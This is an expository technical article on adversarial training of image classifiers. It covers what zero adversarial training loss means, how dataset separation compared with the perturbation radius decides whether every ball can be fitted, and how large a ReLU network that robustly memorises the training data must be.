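# Can neural networks fit adversarial training data exactly? Zero adversarial training loss and the network size it requires

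## Adversarial training and what zero loss means

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network, to give the right label to each training example and to every input close to it. It is one of the more successful defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that the network misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly. When they shifted the pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a single gradient calculation to choose the directions that would raise the network's loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

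### Perturbation balls and the min-max objective

The perturbation ball of radius r around a training point is the set of all inputs within distance r of it. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the summed squared coordinate differences, which gives a round ball. The maximum norm takes the largest absolute coordinate difference, which gives a cube, since every coordinate can move by up to r independently of the others.

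CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark, has N = 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the input dimension d is 3,072. Perturbations are commonly bounded in the maximum norm by r = 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The allowed perturbations form a cube whose corners lie at Euclidean distance r√d from the centre, about 55 times r. The cube is therefore far bigger than the Euclidean ball of radius r, and a theorem about one norm does not carry over to the other at the same radius.

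The training objective is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x' \in B(x_i,\,r)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f for its output, B for the perturbation ball and ℓ for the loss, which measures how badly the output fits the label y. The quantity to the right of "min" is the adversarial training loss, which is the worst loss in each ball, averaged over the training points. With r = 0 it reduces to the ordinary training loss. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, write the objective this way, as a sum over a finite training set. Mądry and colleagues stated it as an average over the whole data distribution. A network can fit the training set perfectly under the first objective and still have a high average loss over the distribution.

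The inner maximum is the awkward part, because the loss can have many separate peaks inside a ball. The usual substitute for an exact answer is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the ball, takes a step uphill in the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. In the maximum norm one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)$$

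where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the ball. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The training procedure then updates the weights as if the input that PGD found were the training example. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this update when the loss is continuously differentiable and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for the networks in question, though in Mądry and colleagues' runs the loss fell steadily anyway.

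### Networks, their size, and random labels

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. That last operation, σ(u) = max{0, u}, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer only multiplies and adds. Width is the number of units in the largest hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers, including the output layer. With L layers of sizes d₁ to d_L, and d₀ = d for the input, the number of parameters is

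$$P = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (d_{\ell-1}+1)\,d_\ell$$

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers per image. With ten outputs, the network has 2,353 × 512 + 513 × 10 = 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 for every training image. It is therefore overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples.

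Papers differ in how they count parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) uses the formula above, which includes weights equal to zero. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) counts only non-zero weights, so a wide network whose weight matrices are mostly zeros has a much smaller parameter count in its results.

Overparameterised networks can fit almost any labels at the training points themselves. Zhang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained with the same settings as before. A small version of the Inception architecture reached 100% training accuracy, and the lowest among the networks they tried was 99.34%, from the 512-unit network. Accuracy on test images was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger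 Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this was awkward for the classical theory because, if these networks amounted to a simple class of functions, training error on random labels should have been high.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights can fit any labels at N distinct points. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then place one ReLU unit just before each projected point. Each unit doesn't change the output at earlier points on the line, so they can choose its weight to correct the output at the next point. The line's direction takes d numbers, the units' positions take N, and their weights take another N. For CIFAR-10 at full size, the total is 103,072.

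This particular construction does not extend to whole balls. With r = 8/255 in the maximum norm, the projection of a single ball onto any line covers at least 3% of the interval covered by all possible images, so the projections of fifty thousand balls must overlap. Where the projection of a cat's ball overlaps that of a truck's, a network that uses only the position along the line must give the same output for images from both balls that share a position. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) argues more generally that existing memorising constructions are often not at all robust to perturbations.

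### Four things called zero

"Zero adversarial training loss" can mean at least four things. To distinguish them, suppose there are two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). For an input x with label y, the prediction is correct exactly when y·f(x) is positive.

Robust error is the share of training points whose ball contains at least one misclassified input. It is zero when y·f(x′) is positive at every point x′ of every ball. The goal is to minimize robust error, but it changes only in jumps of 1/N and so has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smoother loss instead.

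The hinge loss, max{1 − y·f(x′), 0}, is zero when y·f(x′) is at least 1, and the squared loss, (f(x′) − y)², is zero when the output equals the label. A network with finite weights can make both adversarial losses exactly zero. Shi and colleagues construct one such network, whose output equals the label throughout every ball, provided the balls are small compared with the gaps between training points.

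Cross-entropy, the loss that image classifiers often use, behaves differently. With two classes it is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x′))), which is positive for every output. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the argument for ordinary training with a linear model. If the weights separate the data, multiplying them by a growing factor t brings the loss toward zero, but the loss never reaches it. The same argument applies when the model must separate balls around the data points. Shi and colleagues multiply their network's output by log(1/β), for a small number β, and get an adversarial logistic loss of log(1 + β), which can be made as small as one likes but never zero. They call such networks global minima, but strictly the networks are not, because a larger multiple always gives a lower loss.

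Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the size of the weights grows without limit, roughly like log t after t steps, while the cross-entropy loss shrinks like 1/t. So a claim that training "reached" zero cross-entropy can only mean that the loss went below some threshold.

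If the true worst-case cross-entropy, averaged over all N balls, is below (log 2)/N, then robust error is zero. This is because a misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so even one ball containing such an input would raise the average to at least (log 2)/N. For CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 0.000014. An average of 0.01 looks like zero on a plot but allows errors in as many as 721 balls.

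All of this assumes the true maximum loss over each ball, but training logs record only the loss at the input that PGD found. Because that input lies in the ball, its loss is a lower bound on the maximum. The size of the gap is hard to know. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist.

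Longer searches found somewhat more adversarial examples. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps from one start to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts. These figures are for 2017 networks and measure accuracy on test images, not training images. Weak searches are far more misleading. When the same researchers trained networks at a large radius against one-step attacks only, the networks fitted the one-step examples but had no robustness to PGD.

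A single training point at x = 0 with label +1 is enough to show the differences. With r = 1, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. The table gives the worst case over that interval for five classifiers. The last classifier equals 1 except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it has a V-shaped dip down to −2. It uses three ReLU units and is given by f(x) = 1 − 30[σ(x − 0.4) − 2σ(x − 0.5) + σ(x − 0.6)].

| Classifier | Robust error | Hinge loss | Squared loss | Logistic loss | Logistic loss that PGD finds from x = 0 |
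|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.5(x + 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| f(x) = x + 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| f(x) = 10(x + 2) | 0 | 0 | 841 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| f(x) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 with a dip to −2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2.13 | 0.31 |

The three sloping lines classify the whole ball correctly, but how well they score depends on the loss. Multiplying x + 2 by ten nearly eliminates the logistic loss but raises the squared loss to 841, because squared loss penalises an output of 30 for its distance from the label even though the classification is correct. Only the constant function has zero squared loss.

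In the last row, PGD fails completely because the function is flat at x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so the search never moves and returns an input with the right label, zero hinge loss and zero squared loss. A random start has a one in ten chance of landing in the dip, so ten random starts all miss it 35% of the time. The function is contrived, and the tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues found suggests that such dips are not common around real images, but it doesn't prove this for any particular network.

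The choice of loss matters very little for what a network can represent, but a good deal more for what training does. If a network has zero robust error on balls that include their boundary, then y·f(x′) has a smallest value m above zero across all of them, because the network is continuous and there are finitely many balls. Dividing the output by m makes the hinge loss zero, and multiplying the output by ever larger numbers makes cross-entropy tend to zero. For squared loss, dividing the output by m and then clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 with a small added layer of two ReLU units makes it equal the label exactly.

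### Robust memorisation

A network memorises a training set if it gives every training point its label, whatever the labels are. Robust memorisation also requires it to give that label to every other point in the perturbation ball centred on the training point. Kim and colleagues use Euclidean balls without their boundary and require the output to equal the label. Yu and colleagues use maximum-norm balls with their boundary and accept any output nearer to the right label than to the others, which amounts to zero robust error. A network that meets this looser output requirement can be made to meet the stricter one by adding a few units that round its output.

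Robust memorisation must be possible whatever the labels are, so a proof that some network size is sufficient applies to CIFAR-10 and every other dataset with the same dimensions and separation. But a proof that a given size is necessary shows only that at least one such dataset needs it, and CIFAR-10 with its real labels may be easier to fit.

Whether a solution with zero adversarial training loss exists depends on how far apart differently labelled points are compared with the perturbation radius r.

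Mądry and colleagues found an early hint that network size matters in adversarial training. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Their experiment does not show whether the networks were too small to represent a better classifier or only too small for training to find one.

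The next question is whether gradient training reaches a solution, and whether it still does when the labels are random. Existence proofs don't show this because they use weights constructed by hand. Shi and colleagues say they leave open how an optimisation algorithm would find their weights.

A network that fits every ball may still do poorly on new data. In ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on CIFAR-10 without any regularisation. It fitted the training set perfectly with either true or random labels, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones. Adversarial training has a further problem, robust overfitting, in which robust error on new data rises while robust error on the training set is still falling.

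## When the perturbation balls can all be fitted

The half-separation s of a training set is half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. The robustness ratio is the perturbation radius divided by the half-separation, ρ = r/s. Two balls of radius r touch when their centres are 2r apart, so at ρ = 1 the closest pair of balls with different labels just touch. The definition of s excludes distances between points with the same label because a classifier can give their balls the same label even if they overlap. Both s and ρ depend on the norm.

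### Why the limit is ρ = 1

Suppose that ρ is below 1 and that there are two classes. For any input x, let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training point labelled +1, and D₋(x) the distance to the nearest one labelled −1. The following function fits every ball:

$$f(x) = \frac{D_-(x) - D_+(x)}{2(s-r)}$$

Any point x′ in the ball of a training point labelled +1 lies within r of that point, so D₊(x′) is at most r. Every training point labelled −1 is at least 2s from the ball's centre, so by the triangle inequality D₋(x′) is at least 2s − r. The numerator is then at least 2s − 2r, and f(x′) is at least 1. The same argument with the signs swapped shows that f is at most −1 in the balls of points labelled −1, so the hinge loss is zero in every ball. The function is also continuous, because moving x changes D₊ and D₋ by no more than the distance moved.

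*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for any number of classes. The classifier in the proof picks the class nearest to the input. The proof assumes only that differently labelled points are at least 2r apart, which allows ρ = 1. In that case its last inequality permits a tie between classes, so the theorem needs either ρ below 1 or balls without their boundary.

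At ρ = 1, the midpoint between the two closest points with different labels is exactly r from both. If the balls include their boundaries, the midpoint belongs to both balls and would need two labels, so no function works. If the balls exclude their boundaries, they share no point, but Kim and colleagues show that a continuous function still cannot equal the label throughout every ball. Continuity would require its value at the midpoint to be both +1, the limit from one ball, and −1, the limit from the other.

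A continuous function can still have the right sign throughout the open balls, since D₋ − D₊ is positive in one ball, negative in the other, and zero only at the midpoint where they touch. This gives zero robust error but not zero hinge loss. If the output at the midpoint is v, the hinge losses near it approach at least 1 − v for one training point and 1 + v for the other, and these lower bounds add up to 2 for any v.

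When ρ is above 1, the midpoint lies strictly inside both balls. Whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint, one of the two training points has a misclassified input in its ball. This applies to every classifier, continuous or not, so a larger network does not help. Allowing only valid pixel values does not help either, because the midpoint of two images is also within the valid range.

Only the ratio between r and s matters, because rescaling the data changes both by the same factor. If we multiply every coordinate by c, the function f(x/c) fits the new balls exactly as f fitted the old ones. Kim and colleagues point out that a network can compute f(x/c) by dividing its first-layer weights by c, so it needs no extra parameters.

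### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets in the maximum norm, using an exact search to find each training image's nearest training image with a different label. They repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. SVHN consists of photographed house-number digits, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes. The ratios below are calculated from their distances, using a radius of 8/255, which they round to 0.031.

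| Dataset | Radius r | Smallest distance 2s, true labels | ρ, true labels | Smallest distance 2s, random labels | ρ, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 | 0.231 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.67 | 0.012 | about 5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 | 0.000 | infinite |

With the true labels, ρ is below 1 on all four datasets, so for each one there is a continuous function with zero adversarial hinge loss at these radii. On MNIST, such a function still exists at radius 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used, because ρ is 0.81 there.

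The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.212 is the full smallest distance between differently labelled images, so the half-separation s is 0.106 and ρ is about 0.30. Yang and colleagues define the measured quantity as the distance from an image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour, and they compare it with twice the perturbation radius. The figure could be mistaken for half the distance because they also call data "r-separated" when different classes are at least 2r apart. If 0.212 were r, s would be 0.212 and ρ would be 0.15. The MNIST figure confirms that the measured quantity is the full distance. If 0.737 were half a distance, the full distance would be 1.47, but two images with pixels between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1 in the maximum norm. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also treats the separation as the full distance between classes.

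Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual radius. Two balls of radius r need 2r between their centres, so the SVHN radius could grow by a factor of only about 1.5 before the balls touched.

A maximum-norm distance of 0.212 is 54 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in at least one colour value of one pixel. They could be almost identical everywhere else. The minimum depends on a single pair of images, and most images are much farther from any image with another label. The average distance to the nearest such image is 0.479.

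Because s depends on one pair, a single bad label can reduce it to zero. One image appears twice in the SVHN training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so no classifier can fit both copies, even at radius zero. The next closest pair with different labels is an image labelled 5 and one labelled 1, and the label 1 is clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples to get the figure of 0.094. They also set aside three Restricted ImageNet images that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images.

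Leaving the SVHN duplicate in rules out exactly zero loss on the dataset as published, but the effect is very small. The duplicate forces one error in 73,257 examples. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each of the two labels a probability of one half, which adds about 0.00002 to the average loss.

Random labels reduce the distance between differently labelled points, because similar images of the same class often get different labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, CIFAR-10 still had a ratio of 0.50, so a function that fits every ball existed. No such function existed for SVHN. If a network trained on SVHN with random labels fails to reach zero robust error at 8/255, overlap between the balls could be the only reason. The ratio depends on the random draw, since another draw may put different labels on a closer pair.

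### The lowest loss when balls overlap

When ρ is above 1, the global minimum of the adversarial training loss is above zero, and its value depends on which balls overlap. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) describes the overlaps with a conflict graph. Each training point is a vertex, and an edge joins two points if they have different labels and their balls intersect.

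If an edge joins two points, a classifier can label the whole ball correctly around at most one of them. So no edge joins two points whose balls it labels entirely correctly. Conversely, if a set of points has no edges, its differently labelled points are more than 2r apart, so its ratio is below 1 and the distance function above fits all of its balls. The lowest possible robust error is therefore the smallest fraction of points whose removal leaves no edges.

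With two classes, this number is easy to compute from the largest set of edges in which no two share an endpoint. Each edge in the set forces at least one error, and these errors are at different points. By the König–Egerváry theorem, removing one well-chosen endpoint of each edge in the set removes every edge in the graph. So the lowest robust error is the number of edges in the set divided by N. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives an equivalent result by moving one class onto the other, where a move counts as 0 if the two balls intersect and 1 otherwise.

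For example, suppose three points on a line, at 0, 2 and 4, have labels −1, +1 and −1, and r = 1.2. The half-separation is 1, so ρ is 1.2. The middle ball overlaps both of the others, which gives two edges. These edges share the middle point, so we can choose only one, and the lowest robust error is 1/3. A classifier that predicts −1 everywhere achieves this error, since it misclassifies only the middle point.

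Cross-entropy has a different minimum. Let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to a training point's true label anywhere in its ball. If two differently labelled balls overlap, their values of q can add up to at most 1, because the two probabilities must share the same total at any input in the overlap. Bhagoji and colleagues minimise the average of −log q subject to this constraint on every edge. In the example, the middle point can have q = a while the outer points have 1 − a, so the loss to minimise is

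$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log a + 2\log(1-a)\big]$$

The loss is lowest at a = 1/3, where it is about 0.64. A training run on these three points that levels off near 0.64 has therefore found the best available solution, even though its loss is far from zero.

With three or more classes, balls can overlap in pairs without all sharing an input. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the graph to a hypergraph, in which an edge can join any number of points from different classes whose balls all share an input. The values of q along each edge must sum to at most 1. Maximising the average q under these constraints is a linear program, and one minus the maximum is the lowest expected robust error of a classifier that may choose its labels at random.

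If three points from three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, the Euclidean balls of radius r around them overlap in pairs once r reaches 1. All three balls share a point only once r reaches 2/√3 (about 1.155), the distance from a corner to the centre.

| Radius | Lowest robust error with fixed labels | Lowest expected robust error with random choice | Lowest cross-entropy |
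|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (approached, never reached) |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | 2/3 | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 1.155 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

In the middle row, a classifier with fixed labels can protect only one of the three points, because every pair conflicts. A classifier that chooses between the two relevant labels with equal probability in each overlap gets every point right half the time. When all three balls share an input, the randomized classifier must divide the probability there among three labels, and it loses its advantage. Dai and colleagues work through the same two cases for points with unequal weights, but the expressions they print for the lowest loss equal one minus that loss.

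The middle row cannot occur for three balls in the maximum norm, because each ball covers an interval in each coordinate, and three intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point.

On real images, the lowest possible robust error stays at zero for quite large radii. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed it in the maximum norm for 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. It was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5. At that radius, every pixel can move to mid-grey, so every ball contains the same plain grey image and no classifier can do better than guessing.

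Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2021 that, with 5,000 training images per class and perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, the lowest possible cross-entropy for the same two classes rose above zero only beyond a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Adding training images raised this minimum because more perturbation balls overlapped.

Dai and colleagues report a floor of zero on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes at Euclidean radii of 1.0 and 2.0. This provides a check on Yang and colleagues' measurement. A cube with r = 8/255 fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1.74, so if the Euclidean balls of radius 2.0 don't overlap between classes, the cubes don't either. At radius 3.0, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million overlapping triples of images, but including them did not change the computed floor because overlaps between pairs already accounted for it.

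Finding the exact optimum for classifiers with fixed labels is much harder with three or more classes than with two, because choosing which points to give up becomes NP-hard. Dai and colleagues therefore computed lower and upper bounds. These stayed close at the radii used in practice, but the upper bound rose sharply at radii above about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true minimum is less certain there.

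The floor also helps to interpret training results. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated a lowest possible cross-entropy of 0.401 for two Fashion-MNIST classes at a Euclidean radius of 5.0. Adversarial training brought a ResNet-18 to 0.451 and the larger ResNet-101 to 0.42, so most of the remaining loss was unavoidable. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They could not get its robust error much below 0.6 at a radius where the floor was close to zero. Overlapping balls cannot explain that gap, and Dai and colleagues suggest that either the network could not represent a better classifier or training failed to find one.

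### What separation leaves open

A ratio below 1 guarantees that a continuous solution exists, and Yu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can represent one. The existence proof uses a distance function that depends on the position of every training point, and it gives no limit on the size of a network that computes this function. The network could therefore be far larger than any in use.

We can also infer little about new data from the separation of the training set. Bhagoji and colleagues drew samples from two overlapping Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions and found that at small radii the balls around the sampled points did not overlap. The lowest possible loss was zero on the sample but above zero on the distribution, and the difference between the two grew with the dimension. CIFAR-10 has far more dimensions, so wide gaps between its training images are weak evidence that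 the underlying classes are separated.

Yang and colleagues' measurements on test images are better evidence. The smallest distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image with a different label is 0.220, slightly more than the smallest distance within the training set. If close pairs exist in the underlying distribution, they are rare enough not to appear in the test set. Yet a network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified only 43.5% of test images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. When they included the test images in training, a network of the same architecture reached 99.99%. The PGD results therefore suggest that a network can fit the test balls, but adversarial training on the training images alone did not produce one.

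Even if the whole distribution is separated, a learner may not be able to find a robust classifier from a reasonable number of examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that for some distributions, even when a linear classifier separates all the balls, reaching a robust error of ε can take a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d is the dimension. An additional margin between the classes removes the dependence on dimension, and some generalisation theorems for neural networks likewise assume conditions beyond ρ < 1.

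## A network built to fit every ball

When ρ is below 1, a ReLU network of known size can fit every ball. Yu and colleagues prove this for the maximum norm by computing each weight directly from the training data. They number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network outputs a single number, and the predicted class is the one whose number is closest to it. The output equals the label everywhere inside each ball, so the adversarial squared loss is exactly zero.

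### One function for each training point

Let xᵢ be a training point with label yᵢ, and let a superscript (j) pick out the j-th coordinate. Yu and colleagues give each training point its own function:

$$E_i(x) = y_i - \frac{y_i}{2(s-r)}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\sigma\big(x_i^{(j)} - x^{(j)} - r\big) + \sigma\big(x^{(j)} - x_i^{(j)} - r\big)\Big]$$

In each coordinate, x may differ from xᵢ by up to r without leaving the ball. The two ReLU terms measure the overshoot, which is how far x goes beyond that limit. There is one term for each direction, and at most one of them is positive. Eᵢ starts at yᵢ and falls in proportion to the total overshoot across all coordinates.

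Inside the ball around xᵢ, no coordinate overshoots, so Eᵢ = yᵢ. Outside it, at least one coordinate does, so Eᵢ is below yᵢ.

If x lies in the ball around a training point xₖ with a different label, then by the same triangle inequality, x differs from xᵢ by at least 2s − r in some coordinate. The overshoot there is at least 2s − 2r. Multiplying it by yᵢ/(2(s − r)) gives at least yᵢ, and overshoots in other coordinates only lower Eᵢ further, so Eᵢ is at most zero.

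The network outputs the largest of these functions, or zero if they are all negative:

$$F(x) = \max\{0, E_1(x), \dots, E_N(x)\}$$

For x in the ball around xₖ, Eₖ equals yₖ. The functions for other points with the same label are at most yₖ, and those for points with different labels are at most zero, so the maximum is yₖ. Yu and colleagues write that the other functions with the same label are strictly less than yₖ. This is false where two balls with the same label overlap, but the proof only requires that these functions not exceed yₖ.

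For example, a training set might consist of two points in the plane, (0, 0) with label 1 and (1, 0) with label 2, with r = 0.3. The points are 1 apart, so s = 0.5, ρ = 0.6 and 2(s − r) = 0.4. E₁ therefore falls by 2.5 for each unit of overshoot, and E₂ falls by 5.

| Input | E₁ | E₂ | Output | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0), edge of the first ball | 1 | 2 − 5 × 0.4 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
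| (0.5, 0), midpoint | 1 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 | 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0), edge of the second ball | 1 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At the edge of each ball, the other point's function has just reached zero. If it fell any more slowly, it would still be positive there, and Yu and colleagues' proof would fail.

### Computing the maximum layer by layer

Each layer of a ReLU network receives only the previous layer's output, so the network must carry a copy of the input until it has processed the last training point. Because a ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, the first layer adds a constant C to every coordinate, where C is larger than r plus the largest absolute coordinate in the training set. Every coordinate in every ball is then positive, and later ReLUs leave it unchanged.

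Each training point takes two hidden layers. The first has 3d + 1 units:

- 2d units compute the overshoots.
- d units carry the shifted input.
- One unit holds m, the largest value found so far, which starts at zero.

In the next layer, which has d + 2 units, d units carry the input again, one carries m, and one computes σ(Eᵢ − m). The last two values sum to the new maximum, because m + σ(Eᵢ − m) equals Eᵢ if Eᵢ is larger than m, and m otherwise. The following layer adds these two values and starts on the next training point. After the last training point, the output layer adds them.

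At the midpoint (0.5, 0) in the example, with C = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The first layer finds an overshoot of 0.2 from (0, 0) and stores the input as (2.5, 2).
2. The second layer computes σ(E₁ − 0) = σ(1 − 2.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.
3. The third layer sets m to 0.5. It compares the stored input with (3, 2), the shifted second training point, and finds an overshoot of 3 − 2.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.
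4. The fourth layer computes σ(E₂ − m) = σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
5. The output layer adds 0.5 and 0.5 to get 1.

### Size of the network

The network has width 3d + 1 and depth 2N + 1. Yu and colleagues give the number of nonzero parameters as

$$(N-1)(12d+5)+2$$

For CIFAR-10, this network has about 1.84 billion nonzero parameters in 100,001 layers, the widest of which has 9,217 units. That is about 18,000 times as many parameters as Zhang and colleagues' construction needs to fit the training points alone.

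The published formula does not match the layers exactly. It counts 8d parameters for the units that compute the overshoots, but these units have one weight and one bias each, which makes 4d in total. It also omits the two layers for the first training point. A direct count gives (N − 1)(8d + 5) + 9d + 3 parameters. In the small example, that is 42, where the published formula gives 31. For CIFAR-10, the direct count is about 1.23 billion, so the published figure is somewhat too high but of the right order of magnitude.

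Most possible connections between layers are absent, because a unit that carries one coordinate needs only one incoming weight. Kim and colleagues count the absent connections too, as weights of zero, so their total grows like Nd² instead of Nd. For CIFAR-10 that is about 2.8 trillion parameters, the number that an implementation with ordinary dense layers would store.

Neither count depends on the radius, the separation or the number of classes. They are also the same for real and random labels, as long as ρ stays below 1, as it did when Yang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 random labels.

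The network is so large because it stores the whole training set. Every pixel value of every training image appears in two biases, one for each direction of overshoot. Smaller networks are enough when ρ is small, but for some datasets with large ρ the width must be at least about d.

Anyone with the training set can write down the weights in polynomial time, provided they are free to choose the architecture. For a network with only two hidden units, even deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-hard.

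### Weights when the balls nearly touch

The factor yᵢ/(2(s − r)) grows without limit as r approaches s. The gap between the closest balls with different labels is 2(s − r) wide, and the output has to change from one label to the other within it. In the two-point example, the largest such weight is 5 at r = 0.3, 100 at r = 0.49 and 1,000 at r = 0.499.

These weights are moderate at the radii people use on real images. With ten classes, the largest weight is 10/(2(s − r)). At a radius of 8/255, that is about 67 for CIFAR-10 and about 320 for SVHN. Yu and colleagues warn that the weights can become too large to compute with, but this would happen only when ρ is much closer to 1.

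A deeper network could produce a steep slope using many small weights, since ten layers that each double a number multiply it by 1,024. But no network can avoid the steep slope if its output must equal the label throughout every ball.

If it's enough for the output to have the right sign, the slope can stay bounded even as ρ approaches 1. Yu and colleagues show this with another network, for two classes labelled +1 and −1. For an input x, let x_w be the nearest training point and y_w its label. The output is

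$$F(x) = y_w\,\sigma\!\left(1 - \frac{\lVert x - x_w\rVert_\infty}{s}\right)$$

where the double bars denote the maximum-norm distance. The output is ±1 at a training point and shrinks steadily to zero at distance s. Two training points with different labels are at least 2s apart, so wherever the nearest label changes, the output is already zero and there is no jump.

The network's slope, the largest change in output per unit of maximum-norm distance, is 1/s. No network that outputs +1 and −1 at the training points can have a smaller slope, because the two closest points with different labels are 2s apart and their outputs differ by 2. In the two-point example, with the labels changed to +1 and −1, the network outputs 0.4 at (0.3, 0), 0 at (0.5, 0) and −0.4 at (0.7, 0).

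The controlled-slope network can use the same weights for every radius below s, whereas the exact-label network needs new weights for each radius. The exact-label network is also much steeper. It adds up the overshoots in all coordinates, so just outside a corner of a cube, moving every coordinate outward at once lowers the output d times as fast as moving one. For two classes with CIFAR-10's dimension and separation, its slope reaches about 41,000 at radius 8/255, compared with 9.4 for the controlled-slope network.

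But the controlled-slope network is larger. It computes the largest coordinate difference instead of the sum by comparing the differences in pairs, then comparing the larger ones from each pair, and so on until one remains. This takes about log₂ d rounds for each training point, and the network must carry the input through all of them. The number of nonzero parameters grows like Nd log d and the depth like N log d. A two-class training set the size of CIFAR-10 would need about 1.45 million layers. Yu and colleagues leave the extension to more classes open.

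The output also has a smaller margin, with an absolute value that can be as low as 1 − ρ at the edge of a ball. Robust error is still zero, but the hinge loss can be as high as ρ. Dividing the output by 1 − ρ removes the hinge loss but raises the slope to 1/(s − r), which again grows without limit. Near ρ = 1, a network therefore cannot have both a bounded slope and zero hinge loss.

Yu and colleagues' result is slightly weaker for the Euclidean norm, because Euclidean distance involves squares, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Their network reaches a radius of s − γ for a chosen γ, and its size grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

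### Earlier proofs

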